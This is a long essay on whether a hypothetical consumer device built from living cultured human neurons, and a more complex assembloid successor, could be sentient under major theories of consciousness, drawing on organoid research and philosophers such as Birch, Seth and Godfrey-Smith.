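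Some of his evidence comes from fruit fly experiments in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen. In a 2003 study, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved an object through a fly's field of view and recorded two electrical responses, one at 20 to 30 cycles a second and one slower. The faster response depended on the object's shape and on reward, and it was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. The slower response depended on how the object was lit against its background, and it continued during the sleep-like state. The faster response therefore seemed to follow the fly's attention.

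In 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects of different sizes that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to a flickering object, the flicker rate shows up in its brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. Afterwards, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the faster rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

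Godfrey-Smith connects these rhythms to how experience seems to come as a whole. At any moment a person has something in focus, other things in the background, a sense of her body, and a mood that affects all of it. A pattern of activity that covers much of the brain, and that every sense can disturb, would naturally have this character. Block objects that electric lights expose people to flicker all the time, and that this should affect experience more obviously if brain rhythms mattered so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

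The fly experiments are good evidence of attention, but attention may not require experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's visual areas, can walk around obstacles they say they cannot see. The experiments also show that this kind of rhythm does not require a large brain. Godfrey-Smith says even hydra, relatives of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, have large-scale electrical patterns.

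The culture in the example device has synapses and could well produce activity across the whole network, like the bursts in the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated. The fly's rhythm changed according to which object mattered to the fly, but a burst that is the same for every input cannot select anything. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the device would become a stronger candidate for sentience if its rhythms began to favour one input over another, and if the neurons had some control over what they sensed.

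In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith argues that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could not differ in consciousness just because they were made of different materials. But he claims that a computer, however someone programs it, doesn't do the same things inside as a brain. An artificial system with the right physical rhythms might not need to be alive to be conscious. A culture of neurons already has much of the right hardware, which is why he warns about organoids and hybrid systems.

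### Seth's argument from life

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it in a slightly different sense.

The argument begins with a theory of perception that Seth favours, in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match it. What a person consciously sees is the brain's current best guess. The brain also makes predictions about the body, such as its blood oxygen, but mainly to control it. It predicts a healthy level and acts to bring it about, which keeps the body alive. Seth links this kind of prediction to emotion and mood, which feel good or bad, because regulating a body can go well or badly.

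Seth then extends the account to single cells. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its membrane, a process biologists call autopoiesis. He uses the free energy principle, the theory behind the feedback in the Pong experiment, to argue that a cell's self-maintenance and a brain's predictions are in some sense the same physical process. If he is right, an engineer could not remove the living material at any level and keep only the organisation.

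This argument is more convincing about human experience than about the limits of consciousness in general. Regulating a body may well explain why human moods feel the way they do, but it doesn't follow that nothing could experience colour without a body. Seth separates the two claims and says the first is easier to defend. He also argues that biological naturalism deserves attention because everything that most people agree is conscious is alive. But those things also evolved and have bodies, so we can't tell from this pattern which of these properties matters. The device would be alive but have no body, and no one knows whether it would be conscious.

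*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a response published on Substack, objects that Seth's paper offers no strong positive arguments for biological naturalism and spends too long on its opponents' biases. The response treats the lack of such arguments as evidence that biological naturalism is false. That seems fair as mild evidence, but the same reasoning would count against computational functionalism if the replacement argument is as weak as Godfrey-Smith and Seth think.

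Seth argues that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. A commenter in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Seth accepts that simulating a computation can amount to performing it. They disagree about whether consciousness is a kind of computation, and neither example can settle that. The same discussion includes the claim that the free energy principle, if correct, should make people more confident that language models are conscious. The line between life and computation is also disputed. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) contrasts Seth's essay with one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that "life is inherently computational".

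The simulation dispute matters for the silicon duplicate but not for the example device, whose neurons are real. Seth says he is more worried about consciousness emerging by accident in brain organoids than in any new language model. He does not say that organoids are conscious, but he calls them an interesting test case because they are alive but typically have no body and little contact with an environment.

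The pump, heater and filter in the device's base keep the neurons alive, a job that a brain helps to do for its own body. Each neuron maintains itself, but nothing the culture does as a whole affects its supply of oxygen or warmth. The culture has nothing to regulate, so on Seth's account it lacks the main ingredient of good and bad feeling. An engineer could change this by letting the neurons' firing control the pump, so that some patterns brought more oxygen and others less. That might make the device a better sensor, since the neurons' oxygen supply would depend on how they responded, but by Seth's reasoning it would also be likely to make the device suffer.

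### What the views imply about each case

The table applies these views to the four cases. Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Seth discusses a face-recognising sensor of this kind, so the entries for the device follow from their general claims.

| Case | Computational functionalism | Godfrey-Smith | Seth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | Conscious only if its program includes the right computations, which face recognition probably does not | Not conscious | Very unlikely to be conscious |
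| Silicon duplicate of a brain | Conscious, if it performs the brain's computations | Possibly conscious if the hardware has brain-like rhythms, but not as a program on an ordinary computer | Conscious only if the hardware is in some sense alive |
| Living-neuron device | Depends on what the neurons and software compute | Doubtful, because it has nervous tissue but almost no point of view | Uncertain, because it is alive but has no body to regulate |
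| Fly | Depends on what its brain computes | A serious candidate, perhaps conscious to some degree | Possible, because it is alive and regulates a body |

Functionalists, Godfrey-Smith and Seth disagree most sharply about the silicon duplicate. None of them gives a firm answer on whether the device would be sentient, but each is uncertain for a different reason. A functionalist needs to know what the culture computes, Godfrey-Smith would look for selective rhythms and a point of view, and Seth would ask what the culture does to stay alive. A simple device with a one-way signal is a weak candidate for sentience by all three criteria.

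Seth suggests that consciousness may be a computation that only living systems can perform. This would be the case if the relevant computations were "mortal", the term Talavera and Ulmann used for learning that cannot survive the hardware. Someone who held this view could deny that the chip was conscious, remain undecided about the device, and still hold that minds compute. Theories based on integrated information divide the cases differently, because under them consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, and life has no special role.

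### Necessary but not sufficient

Living cells could be necessary for consciousness without being enough for it. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) separates two claims. The first is that every experience has a biological basis, meaning a biological state that is enough to produce it. The second, which Saad calls the biological requirement, is only that nothing can have an experience without having some biological state. Saad doesn't defend the requirement, but argues that it is the claim that matters most for whether AI could be conscious. If it is true, the ordinary chip and the silicon duplicate are not conscious, assuming that neither contains anything biological. The device with living neurons would meet the requirement, but that wouldn't show whether it is conscious.

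Living neurons are probably not enough to make a device sentient. A person under deep general anaesthesia apparently feels nothing, even though billions of their neurons are still alive and connected. Even biological naturalists reject the view that all living things are conscious, and the kidney cells in some versions of the Konikore were alive just as neurons are.

Warwick's argument about robots with human neurons does not work against everyone who denies that computers can be conscious. Some of them may believe that living cells are necessary for consciousness but not that they are sufficient. They can consistently deny that either the chip or the device feels anything, but they still have to say what else is needed.

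Saad also points out that the basis of an experience might be only partly biological. On some theories, a perceptual experience depends on a reliable connection between a brain state and a quality in the surroundings, such as a colour. On others, it depends on the body's ability to move and sense. A culture of neurons might then need a camera or wheels to have certain experiences, which makes it harder to say which part of the product would be having them.

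### Which part would be the subject

Undark (2025) reports the philosopher Mihretu Guta's view that consciousness is always a property of a subject. If so, anyone who thinks the device might feel something has to say what that subject is. It could be the culture alone, the culture together with the encoder and decoder, or the whole product, including the camera and the pump.

The culture is the best candidate for sentience in a device whose signals run only one way. If the owner disconnects the decoder but leaves the camera and encoder running, the neurons receive the same pulses as before and fire in the same way. The device no longer recognises anyone, but it would be odd if removing a program that only read the neurons' output could stop them from feeling something.

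This also suggests that the culture's experience, if it had any, would not be of faces. Although the product recognises the lodger, the neurons receive only pulses, so a culture might find a certain pattern unpleasant without knowing that it meant the lodger was home.

The larger system has a better claim in a closed loop, where the decoder's output determines the next pulses, because removing the decoder changes what happens in the tissue. A functionalist might then count the neurons and software as one mind if together they had the right organisation. But the functionalist also needs a rule for where that mind ends, because the owner's phone receives signals too. Seth reports an argument by Derek Shiller that, without limits on what counts as a part, even a bucket of water could briefly match the organisation of a brain if someone divided it up in the right way. One of Shiller's limits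 is that parts must play their roles through their own causal powers. Living neurons would probably meet that condition, but Shiller doubts that current artificial neural networks do.

The theories that include the surroundings in their account of experience do not automatically make them part of the subject. Someone's experience of red may depend partly on the tomato in front of her, but the tomato isn't having the experience. Similarly, the camera could help determine what the culture experiences without being part of the subject.

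On Seth's account, by contrast, the subject might have to be smaller than the culture. Each neuron makes and maintains its own membrane, but the culture's boundary is a factory-made plastic wall. By the standard of self-maintenance, the chamber holds 800,000 separate living things that happen to be in contact. An animal's cells are also separate, but together they maintain a skin and a body. On Godfrey-Smith's account, a shared electrical rhythm might be enough to make the culture one thing. If the culture split into groups of neurons with no common rhythm, there might be several subjects or none.

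How the owner should think about replacing a cartridge would depend on whether the subject is the culture or the whole product. If it is the culture, each replacement removes one subject and introduces another, at least twice a year. If it is the whole product, a replacement is more like a drastic transplant, and the stored faces remain in the base. The first description seems more accurate for a one-way device, because the base contains the records but nothing that could plausibly feel.

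### Whether being manufactured matters

The fact that people designed the device and a factory assembled it does not show that it could not feel. A child conceived in a laboratory dish is as sentient as any other. A fly built as an atom-for-atom copy of a living one would presumably feel whatever the original felt.

A system's history matters on a few theories. Saad mentions versions of the view about reliable connections that take into account what evolution selected a brain state to respond to. Evolution never selected human cortical neurons to detect sour milk through an electrode, so on such a theory the culture might not perceive the milk at all. A defender of the device could reply that training is also a kind of selection. Such a theory is about perception, though, and would not obviously rule out simple discomfort.

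It is also misleading to call the neurons manufactured, because a cell continually makes itself, unlike a factory's products. Seth notes that even synthetic biology has so far modified living cells rather than building them from scratch. The neurons on the chip still have their evolved machinery, including the close links between firing and metabolism that make neurons so difficult to copy in silicon.

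Cells also don't always behave as their origin would suggest. Seth describes "anthrobots", clusters that Michael Levin's group grew from human windpipe cells. The cells normally stay in place, but the clusters move around by themselves. Seth sees no direct connection to consciousness, but the example shows why a company could not rule out that its device feels just by saying it never designed the device to feel.

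The device's origin matters more as evidence of whether it can feel. Pain helps an animal protect its body, so evolution gives us a reason to expect it in animals with nervous systems, especially those that nurse their wounds. No such history explains why a culture of neurons that has never had a body would find one pattern of pulses worse than another. This makes feeling less likely in the device than in a fly, though a maker who wanted the neurons to avoid mistakes might end up creating a reason for some pulses to feel worse than others.

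## What theories of consciousness say about the device

The title of the paper on the Pong experiment includes the word "sentience", and the argument that followed was mostly about how to use that word. Settling that argument would not tell us whether such neurons feel anything, which is a question that requires a theory of consciousness.

### The dispute over the word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues proposed that a system is sentient if it responds to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Arenson's blood pressure monitor responds to her body but never adapts, so it arguably doesn't meet the full definition. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up does meet it, although few people think such a thermostat has feelings.

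In March 2023, five months after the paper appeared, the same journal published a protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Its 30 signatories defended the negative reaction among scientists and questioned the original paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were scientifically important but "simple" circuit responses.

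The Pong researchers replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They said they had meant "sentient" as a technical term with a weaker meaning than usual, like "surprise" and "belief" in the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise" is a measure of improbability and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They denied seeking controversy and pointed out that they had added a clear definition during peer review. They proposed that future papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

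A glossary would help people who open the paper, but many more will see only the title. The reply also mentions an analysis that classed under 9 per cent of responses to the work as negative. That is weak support for the wording, because some enthusiastic readers may have taken "sentience" in its ordinary sense.

Using "sentience" loosely can do more harm than using "surprise" in its technical sense, because people make laws about sentience. For this reason, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, strongly advises against the loose sense in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024). He notes that animal law and the science of animal welfare use the word for the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Seth avoids the word altogether, and *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* mentions people who would apply it to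 plants. If both senses stayed in use, the maker of the door sensor could truthfully call it sentient in an advertisement and truthfully tell a regulator that it isn't.

### Friston's account

Friston set out the theory behind the technical sense in a short article. Friston (2023), in *The sentient organoid?*, describes an organoid as having an inside, an outside and a boundary of inputs and outputs, known as a Markov blanket. In the door sensor, the inputs are the pulses that reach the neurons, and the outputs are the spikes that the chip records. Friston treats the activity inside the boundary as a model of whatever causes the inputs. Free energy measures how poorly the model is doing:

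*free energy = complexity − accuracy*.

Accuracy is how well the updated model accounts for the input, and complexity is how far it departs from the model before the update.

Suppose the model gives a 90 per cent chance that the person at the door is a family member and a 10 per cent chance that it is a stranger. A pattern of pulses arrives that family members produce 20 per cent of the time and strangers 80 per cent of the time. The probability of this pattern was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26, so the chance that the person is a family member falls to 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent. With natural logarithms, the complexity of this update is 0.16 and its accuracy is −1.18, so the free energy is about 1.35. This equals −ln 0.26, the surprise of the input, because the update was exact. An inexact update would give a higher free energy. A spreadsheet can do the same calculation, so the calculation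 is not evidence of feeling.

Friston adds that in what he calls sentient behaviour, a system acts on the world in ways that change its own inputs. A spreadsheet does not do this. Neither does the one-way form of the example device, unless one counts the owner, who gets a message, opens the door and so changes what the camera sees. The Pong cultures met this condition because moving the paddle affected the next pulses.

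A more organised successor would meet it too. Suppose a later model, the assembloid device, contains fused cortical, thalamic and midbrain tissue, and its neurons aim the camera. Nobody can build such a device yet, but the engineering reasons for wanting one are clear enough, and some researchers also have a scientific reason. *'Consciousnessoids'* suggests studying consciousness by engineering organoids that imitate the features of a conscious neural system.

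Friston asks whether such tissue could learn the causal structure of its world from scratch or would need expectations built in by evolution. He thinks the early evidence suggests that cultures can learn it from scratch at a minimal level. He does not discuss felt experience. An assembloid device that aimed its camera well would be sentient in his technical sense, but whether it felt anything would remain an open question.

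### Integrated information theory

Andrea Lavazza argues in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that whether an organoid is considered conscious depends on which theory of consciousness one adopts. Organoids qualify most easily under integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The theory identifies consciousness with the power of a system's parts to affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

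To find Φ, one cuts the influence of one part of the system on the rest and works out how much this changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. Φ is the smallest change that any such cut produces. If group A sends signals to group B but receives none back, cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, so Φ for the pair is zero. The example device as a whole is also a one-way chain, from camera to encoder to neurons to decoder.

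Inside the chamber, however, the neurons connect back to one another, so almost any cut would change something. The culture's Φ is therefore above zero, and on this theory the culture, or some cluster of cells within it, already has some sort of experience. When several overlapping systems have a Φ above zero, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, according to the theory. In the assembloid device, the camera loop would join tissue and electronics in a circle, but they would communicate through so few electrodes that the tissue alone would probably have a higher Φ than the whole.

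Nobody can say how high the score would be, because there are too many ways of dividing the network to check them all. A system of *n* neurons can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which for 300 neurons is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theory implies that a network whose neurons can only all fire at once or all stay silent would score poorly, since it has few distinct states. The bursts that Nadimi and colleagues recorded came close to that pattern.

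Lavazza and Massimini (2018) considered the theory especially relevant to organoids, partly because it allows consciousness to come in degrees. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, suggesting that the theory sets a threshold so low that simple organoids might meet it. They apply this only to organoids with several brain regions. The reason for this restriction is unclear, because if any Φ above zero is enough, a single region or a flat culture meets the threshold too.

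Because the theory attributes consciousness so widely, Birch argues against basing decisions on its full form. It would also make kidney and heart organoids conscious, and he finds no empirical support for that. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, object that the theory starts from supposedly self-evident axioms about experience. They deny both that the axioms are self-evident and that biology justifies its theories this way. The wider field is also divided. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* (2023), a public letter against the theory worried even some scientists who respected its signatories.

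Even if the theory is right, the device might not be sentient. Sentience requires experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant, and the theory's supporters have not explained what makes them so. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* predicts that neutral experiences would be the easiest kind for an organoid to have. The culture might have only a faint, neutral experience, in which case no one could treat it well or badly.

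### Global workspace theory

The brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconsciously. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it wins a competition for a limited "workspace" that makes it available to all the other processes. For example, someone who smells burning while reading stops taking in the words because the smell has displaced them from the workspace and now guides her memory, speech and movement.

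The condition therefore requires specialised systems, a bottleneck that only a little information can pass through, and a broadcast that reaches systems able to use it. Wood and colleagues suggest that organoids already have large-scale broadcasting to some extent and will soon have more, but activity that spreads everywhere is only part of what the theory requires. The example device fails the condition even though its neurons are well connected. Its flat culture has no specialised systems to compete for access to the broadcast, or to use a signal that spreads across the whole chip.

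The assembloid device could come much closer if it recognised both faces and smells. One region could handle the camera and another the chemical sensor, with only one at a time controlling where the camera pointed and what the midbrain tissue reinforced. An engineer might choose this arrangement simply because the device has one camera and can't point it at the milk and the door at the same time. The device would still need the signal from the region in control to reach the other region and change what that region did.

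An engineer could also build the workspace in software and use the neurons as one of its inputs. Under global workspace theory, the candidate for consciousness would then be the whole product, and the neurons might be no more conscious than a person's retina.

Recurrent processing theory, a related view, has weaker requirements. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that a visual experience arises when signals pass back and forth within the sensory areas and bind separate features, such as colour and shape, into one object. The culture has plenty of feedback between cells, but it doesn't have separate groups of cells for separate features, and the encoder reduces the face to a few dozen numbers before the cells receive it. An assembloid of connected thalamic and cortical tissue might bind some features if it received a richer signal, so a device containing one would probably satisfy this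 theory before it satisfied the other cortical theories.

### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a person with blindsight can avoid an obstacle but has no visual experience of it, because she does not represent herself as seeing it.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's version is easy to apply to a machine. The brain has to work out whether activity in its sensory areas comes from the world, from imagination or from random noise, and Lau proposes that conscious perception depends on the mechanism that does this. He locates this mechanism in the front of the prefrontal cortex in people, but allows that other animals might do it differently.

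The neurons in the example device have no such mechanism. The base unit might check each night whether the culture's responses had drifted, but the check would run in software and its result would never reach the neurons. A decoder that reported only 70 per cent confidence in identifying a face would be representing its own reliability rather than an experience, and it too would be outside the tissue.

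A device might meet Lau's condition without a human prefrontal cortex. Neurons fire spontaneously, and a door sensor that registered this firing as a visitor would give false alarms. To prevent them, an engineer could train a second piece of tissue to distinguish activity in the first caused by the camera from spontaneous activity, and use its output to control what the first piece did next. That would be a crude version of Lau's mechanism. Other higher-order theorists require more. Edmund Rolls, for example, requires something like structured thought about one's own states, which no planned assembloid would be capable of.

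### Theories of feeling that centre on the brainstem

Scientists such as Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms look for feeling in the brainstem, an older part of the brain that connects the rest of it to the spinal cord. The upper part of the brainstem, the midbrain, combines information about the body's needs with information about the surroundings. They think this is enough for a basic form of sentience, even without a cortex. Birch thinks people should take seriously the possibility that children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex, are sentient.

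The example device contains only cortical neurons, so theories that locate feeling below the cortex give no reason to think it feels anything. Birch points out that this reverses the pattern in debates about fish and insects, where people who hold these theories are usually the most willing to attribute feeling to the animals. With cortical tissue in a dish, they have less reason for concern than people who think feeling depends on the cortex.

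Adding midbrain tissue to the assembloid device would change this, though supporters of brainstem theories might disagree about how much. Birch would worry about midbrain tissue that functioned as it does in an animal. Croxford and Bayne argue that Birch misread Merker in an earlier paper. On their reading, Merker thinks the midbrain matters only because it combines signals from the body with signals from the world, so midbrain tissue that received neither would not meet this condition.

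Their reading seems better, but it should not reassure a manufacturer much. The camera would give the tissue signals from the world, and if the neurons could also detect how much oxygen the pump was supplying, they would have something like a signal from a body. A sensible product would combine the two kinds of information if it raised an alarm when its neurons were in trouble.

### Birch's comparison with brain death

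Birch identifies five positions on sentience that he thinks scientists should all treat as realistic, which could help people who have to make decisions despite the disagreement. On the narrowest, sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have. The second requires the mammalian neocortex, and the third also accepts structures that do the same job in other animals, such as birds. On the widest two, the midbrain is enough, either in vertebrates alone or also in animals with something equivalent, such as insects. He leaves out theories with too little evidence, including the idea that a spinal cord could feel by itself.

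Jonathan Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be detailed enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. The label means that people should discuss which precautions would be proportionate, even though the system may turn out not to be sentient.

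The example device's 800,000 neurons are poor evidence for or against sentience. Birch does not think having few neurons rules it out, and he counts bees, which have about a million, as candidates. Having many neurons is also weak evidence of sentience. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can have largely normal minds apart from trouble with movement.

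Birch's main reason for doubting that current organoids are sentient is that they have no brainstem. Doctors diagnose brain death, in the sense he discusses, by establishing that the brainstem has permanently stopped working, and nobody who holds any of the five positions thinks a patient in that state can feel. Those who think the cortex produces experience usually compare the brainstem to a power cable, which a computer needs even though the cable runs no programs. A cortical organoid has no equivalent of that cable, and Birch knows of none that has sleep-wake cycles.

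One weakness of the comparison is that a patient's cortex depended on the brainstem to keep it active, whereas a neural culture never had one and fires anyway. If the brainstem matters only because it keeps the cortex active in a coordinated way, something else might do the same job in a dish. Birch allows for this in his "brainstem rule", under which an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates its arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. He leaves open that there are other ways to become a candidate.

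The example device is not a candidate under this rule, because its encoder stimulates the neurons but does not regulate how alert the whole network is. A manufacturer might get closer by accident. The neurons' responses can fade with repeated use, so the base might rest them at night and rouse them in the morning. If the tissue began to switch between two overall states in step with this routine, as a brain does when it sleeps and wakes, the base would be acting rather like an artificial brainstem.

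Birch also describes findings that worry him. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues reported recordings from cortical organoids they grew for ten months. The organoids alternated between quiet periods and synchronised bursts, roughly as the brains of premature babies do. A statistical model trained to estimate babies' ages from their brain waves could also estimate the ages of organoids older than 25 weeks, with moderate accuracy. The two kinds of activity therefore have something in common, though they may differ in most other ways.

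Other organoids have formed optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop, on their own. Birch writes in The Wall Street Journal's *When the Brain Cells in the Petri Dish Stare Back* that these disturbed him most. Organoids have also grown connections into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. The maker of an assembloid device would give the tissue a camera and some control over the camera, deliberately adding the kinds of connection that worry Birch when they form in a laboratory.

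He also warns against assuming that tissue without a body cannot suffer. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, so the brain's pain mechanisms can become active without any injury. If an organoid developed similar pathways, stray activity might trigger them. This argument answers Kagan's point about missing pain receptors better than general talk of grief or fear does. But it applies only to tissue that has developed such pathways, and there is no sign that a flat culture has.

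### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne, philosophers at Monash University, think even Birch is too cautious about most organoids. A recent review listed 22 theories of consciousness, and none has general support, so they propose two conditions that supporters of most theories should accept.

Some researchers argue that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has a history of embodiment, meaning that it has had a body and interacted with the world. Their argument is meant to persuade even people who think that consciousness happens entirely inside the head. Many brain states, such as those in seizures and dreamless sleep, support no experience. To learn which ones do, scientists have to start from brains they know to be conscious, and all of those developed in bodies. An organoid's activity has never had to regulate a body or keep track of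 its surroundings, so there is little reason to expect it to be the kind that supports experience. A dreaming person is cut off from the world too, but her brain has had years of contact with it.

Croxford and Bayne support this with evidence from cataracts. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten have permanent trouble seeing sharply and perceiving shapes. People who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as they are removed, even decades later. But the first group can still see, and they were conscious all along through their other senses. The evidence shows that a brain without certain input develops badly, but it doesn't show that such a brain would have no experience at all.

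The other condition is that a system must have representations to be conscious. Seaweed on a beach might spell "dragon", but it represents nothing unless someone or something treats it as a word. In the same way, a pattern of spikes represents a face only if some system uses it as a sign of a face. Croxford and Bayne doubt that anything in an isolated organoid uses the organoid's activity this way. By their standard, a laptop or a self-driving car is a more plausible candidate for consciousness.

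### Whether sensors and a closed loop make a difference

Croxford and Bayne limit their argument to organoids with no sensory input or motor output. They explicitly exclude tissue connected to robots or computers, so their conclusion does not cover either version of the door sensor, though their reasons may still apply to both.

The one-way device meets the condition about representation only because the decoder, a program outside the tissue, treats a certain set of spikes as a sign of the lodger. The product as a whole has representations, just as an ordinary phone does, but the neurons might have none of their own. The device does worse on embodiment, because its neurons receive little input and do nothing that affects that input. They have almost no history of interacting with the world, and the reasons for doubting that organoids are conscious apply to them almost unchanged.

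This argument is much weaker for tissue in a closed loop. Croxford and Bayne conclude their discussion of embodiment by saying that neural states must have adapted either to regulating a body or to tracking the surroundings. An assembloid that aimed a camera at visitors for months would have adapted to its surroundings, and the tissue itself would use some of its activity patterns to guide the camera's next movement. The Pong cultures are a less clear case because their closed loop ran only in 20-minute sessions, and whatever they learned did not reliably last until the next one.

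A critic could object that aiming a camera is too little embodiment to count. That may be right, but the critic would need to say how much is enough. A newborn baby has done very little with its hands, and a person paralysed from birth still has a rich mental life. In both cases the brain helps to regulate the body, which suggests that regulation matters more than movement. An embodiment condition based on regulation would be close to Seth's view, and much more contentious than the one Croxford and Bayne hoped nearly everyone would accept.

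Undark describes another objection, which would rule out both devices. On this view, a whole human being is conscious and a brain is not, so an organoid can never be conscious because it is only a part. This argument works for a piece of somebody's brain, but the neurons in the sensor were never part of anybody's brain, and a fly is not part of a human either. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the product, or the tissue with its camera, could not be a new kind of whole.

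Wood and colleagues reject the view that consciousness requires a body. They note that the beginnings of networks associated with consciousness appear in organoids without sensory input, and argue that organoids in good conditions keep developing on their own. They think sceptics should have to explain why consciousness would be the only brain function that failed to appear. Croxford and Bayne place the burden of proof on those who think organoids could be conscious without a body, because every known conscious brain has had one.

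Neither move provides new evidence, and the argument from natural development has the further problem that organoids do not reliably develop towards a mature brain. Arlotta doubts that even her long-lived ones could fully mature without blood vessels, large-scale structure and sensory input. If development stops without those conditions, consciousness would be one of many functions that fail to appear. An assembloid device would supply some of these conditions, so the argument is more relevant to it than to the organoids it was meant for.

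### Theories that do not mention brains

Researchers in diverse intelligence, a field that looks for what very different kinds of agent have in common, take the more radical view that a device may not need a brain's structure to meet these theories' conditions. Most of the conditions concern integration, broadcasting, self-monitoring or prediction, and none of them describes a brain. Organisms without neurons also show some of the flexible behaviour that people associate with minds. Under a theory that doesn't mention brains, the example device's lack of brain structure is therefore no reason to dismiss it if it meets the theory's condition in some other way.

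This is a fair warning against judging tissue by its appearance. Birch partly agrees, since two of the five positions in his range accept other brain structures that do the same job as the neocortex or the midbrain. But a theory that doesn't mention brains can still set a condition that is hard to meet. Global workspace theory allows a workspace made of anything, but the flat culture doesn't have one.

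The argument also means that living cells alone are no reason to worry about the sensor. If neurons have no special role in consciousness, the encoder and decoder deserve the same scrutiny as the tissue, and so does an ordinary phone. The theories may also be incomplete. Scientists developed them to explain differences between conscious and unconscious states in people, who all have bodies, brainstems and many other features in common. If consciousness depends on one of these shared features, a theory could omit it and still be right about every human case. The error would appear only in a system that lacked the feature.

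The table applies each view to the two devices. A device that met a view's condition for consciousness would not necessarily have good or bad experiences, except under the brainstem theories, which treat feeling as the basis of consciousness.

| View | Main condition | Example device | Assembloid device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Parts that affect one another as a whole | Met by the neurons, perhaps weakly | Met, probably more strongly |
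| Global workspace theory | Specialised systems compete, and the winner's signal reaches the rest | Not met | Possible, if several regions share one bottleneck and use what passes through it |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback binds separate features into an object | Not met, though the neurons have feedback | Possible, with richer sensory input |
| Higher-order theories | The system represents its own states | Not met | Not met without tissue that monitors other tissue |
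| Brainstem theories | Bodily needs and surroundings combine in the midbrain or an equivalent | Not met | Possible, if the tissue also senses its own condition |
| Friston (technical sense only) | Actions change the system's own inputs | Not met in the one-way form | Met |
| Birch's brainstem rule (for candidates) | Regulated arousal and sleep-wake cycles | Not met | Met if midbrain tissue or the base unit produces them |
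| Croxford and Bayne (necessary conditions only) | A history of embodiment, and representations that the system uses | Barely met, if at all | Arguably met after months of controlling the camera |

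## How sentience in the device could be detected

Finding out whether a real device met any of these conditions would require taking measurements from its neurons, because it would lack the signs of feeling that people normally rely on. The door sensor, for example, has no voice or face and cannot pull away from something that hurts it.

### Why the usual evidence is missing

Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out that doctors often judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious by looking for a blink or a flinch, and that an organoid can do neither. Birch notes that the most widely accepted markers of sentience in animals are also behavioural. When researchers asked patients who could not move to think about walking, some showed activity in the brain's motor areas. But this test depends on the patient understanding the request, and nobody knows how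 to ask a neural culture to do anything.

The decoder determines what the device's output means. An engineer could make the same burst of spikes turn on a green light or play a recorded scream, and the scream would reflect only the engineer's choice. If the neurons were in distress, a decoder trained to sort faces would still classify their activity as a face.

Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, also have few ways to signal. Some can communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, but they can agree with a nurse that up means yes, whereas the neurons in the sensor have no part in deciding what their signals mean.

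### Islands of awareness

In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini introduced the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system that cannot show that it is conscious. Such islands might exist in hospital patients. Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Sentient Brains in a Dish?*, point out that intensive care saves people whose injuries may leave areas of working cortex completely cut off from the outside world.

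Another possible case is a brain kept working outside the body. In 2019, a team at Yale partly revived the brains of pigs that had been dead for hours, and used drugs to prevent brain-wide activity. Scientific American reports that when the researchers saw what looked like coordinated activity in one brain, they stopped at once. A neurologist concluded that the pattern was not consistent with consciousness, but the researchers still anaesthetised the brains as a precaution.

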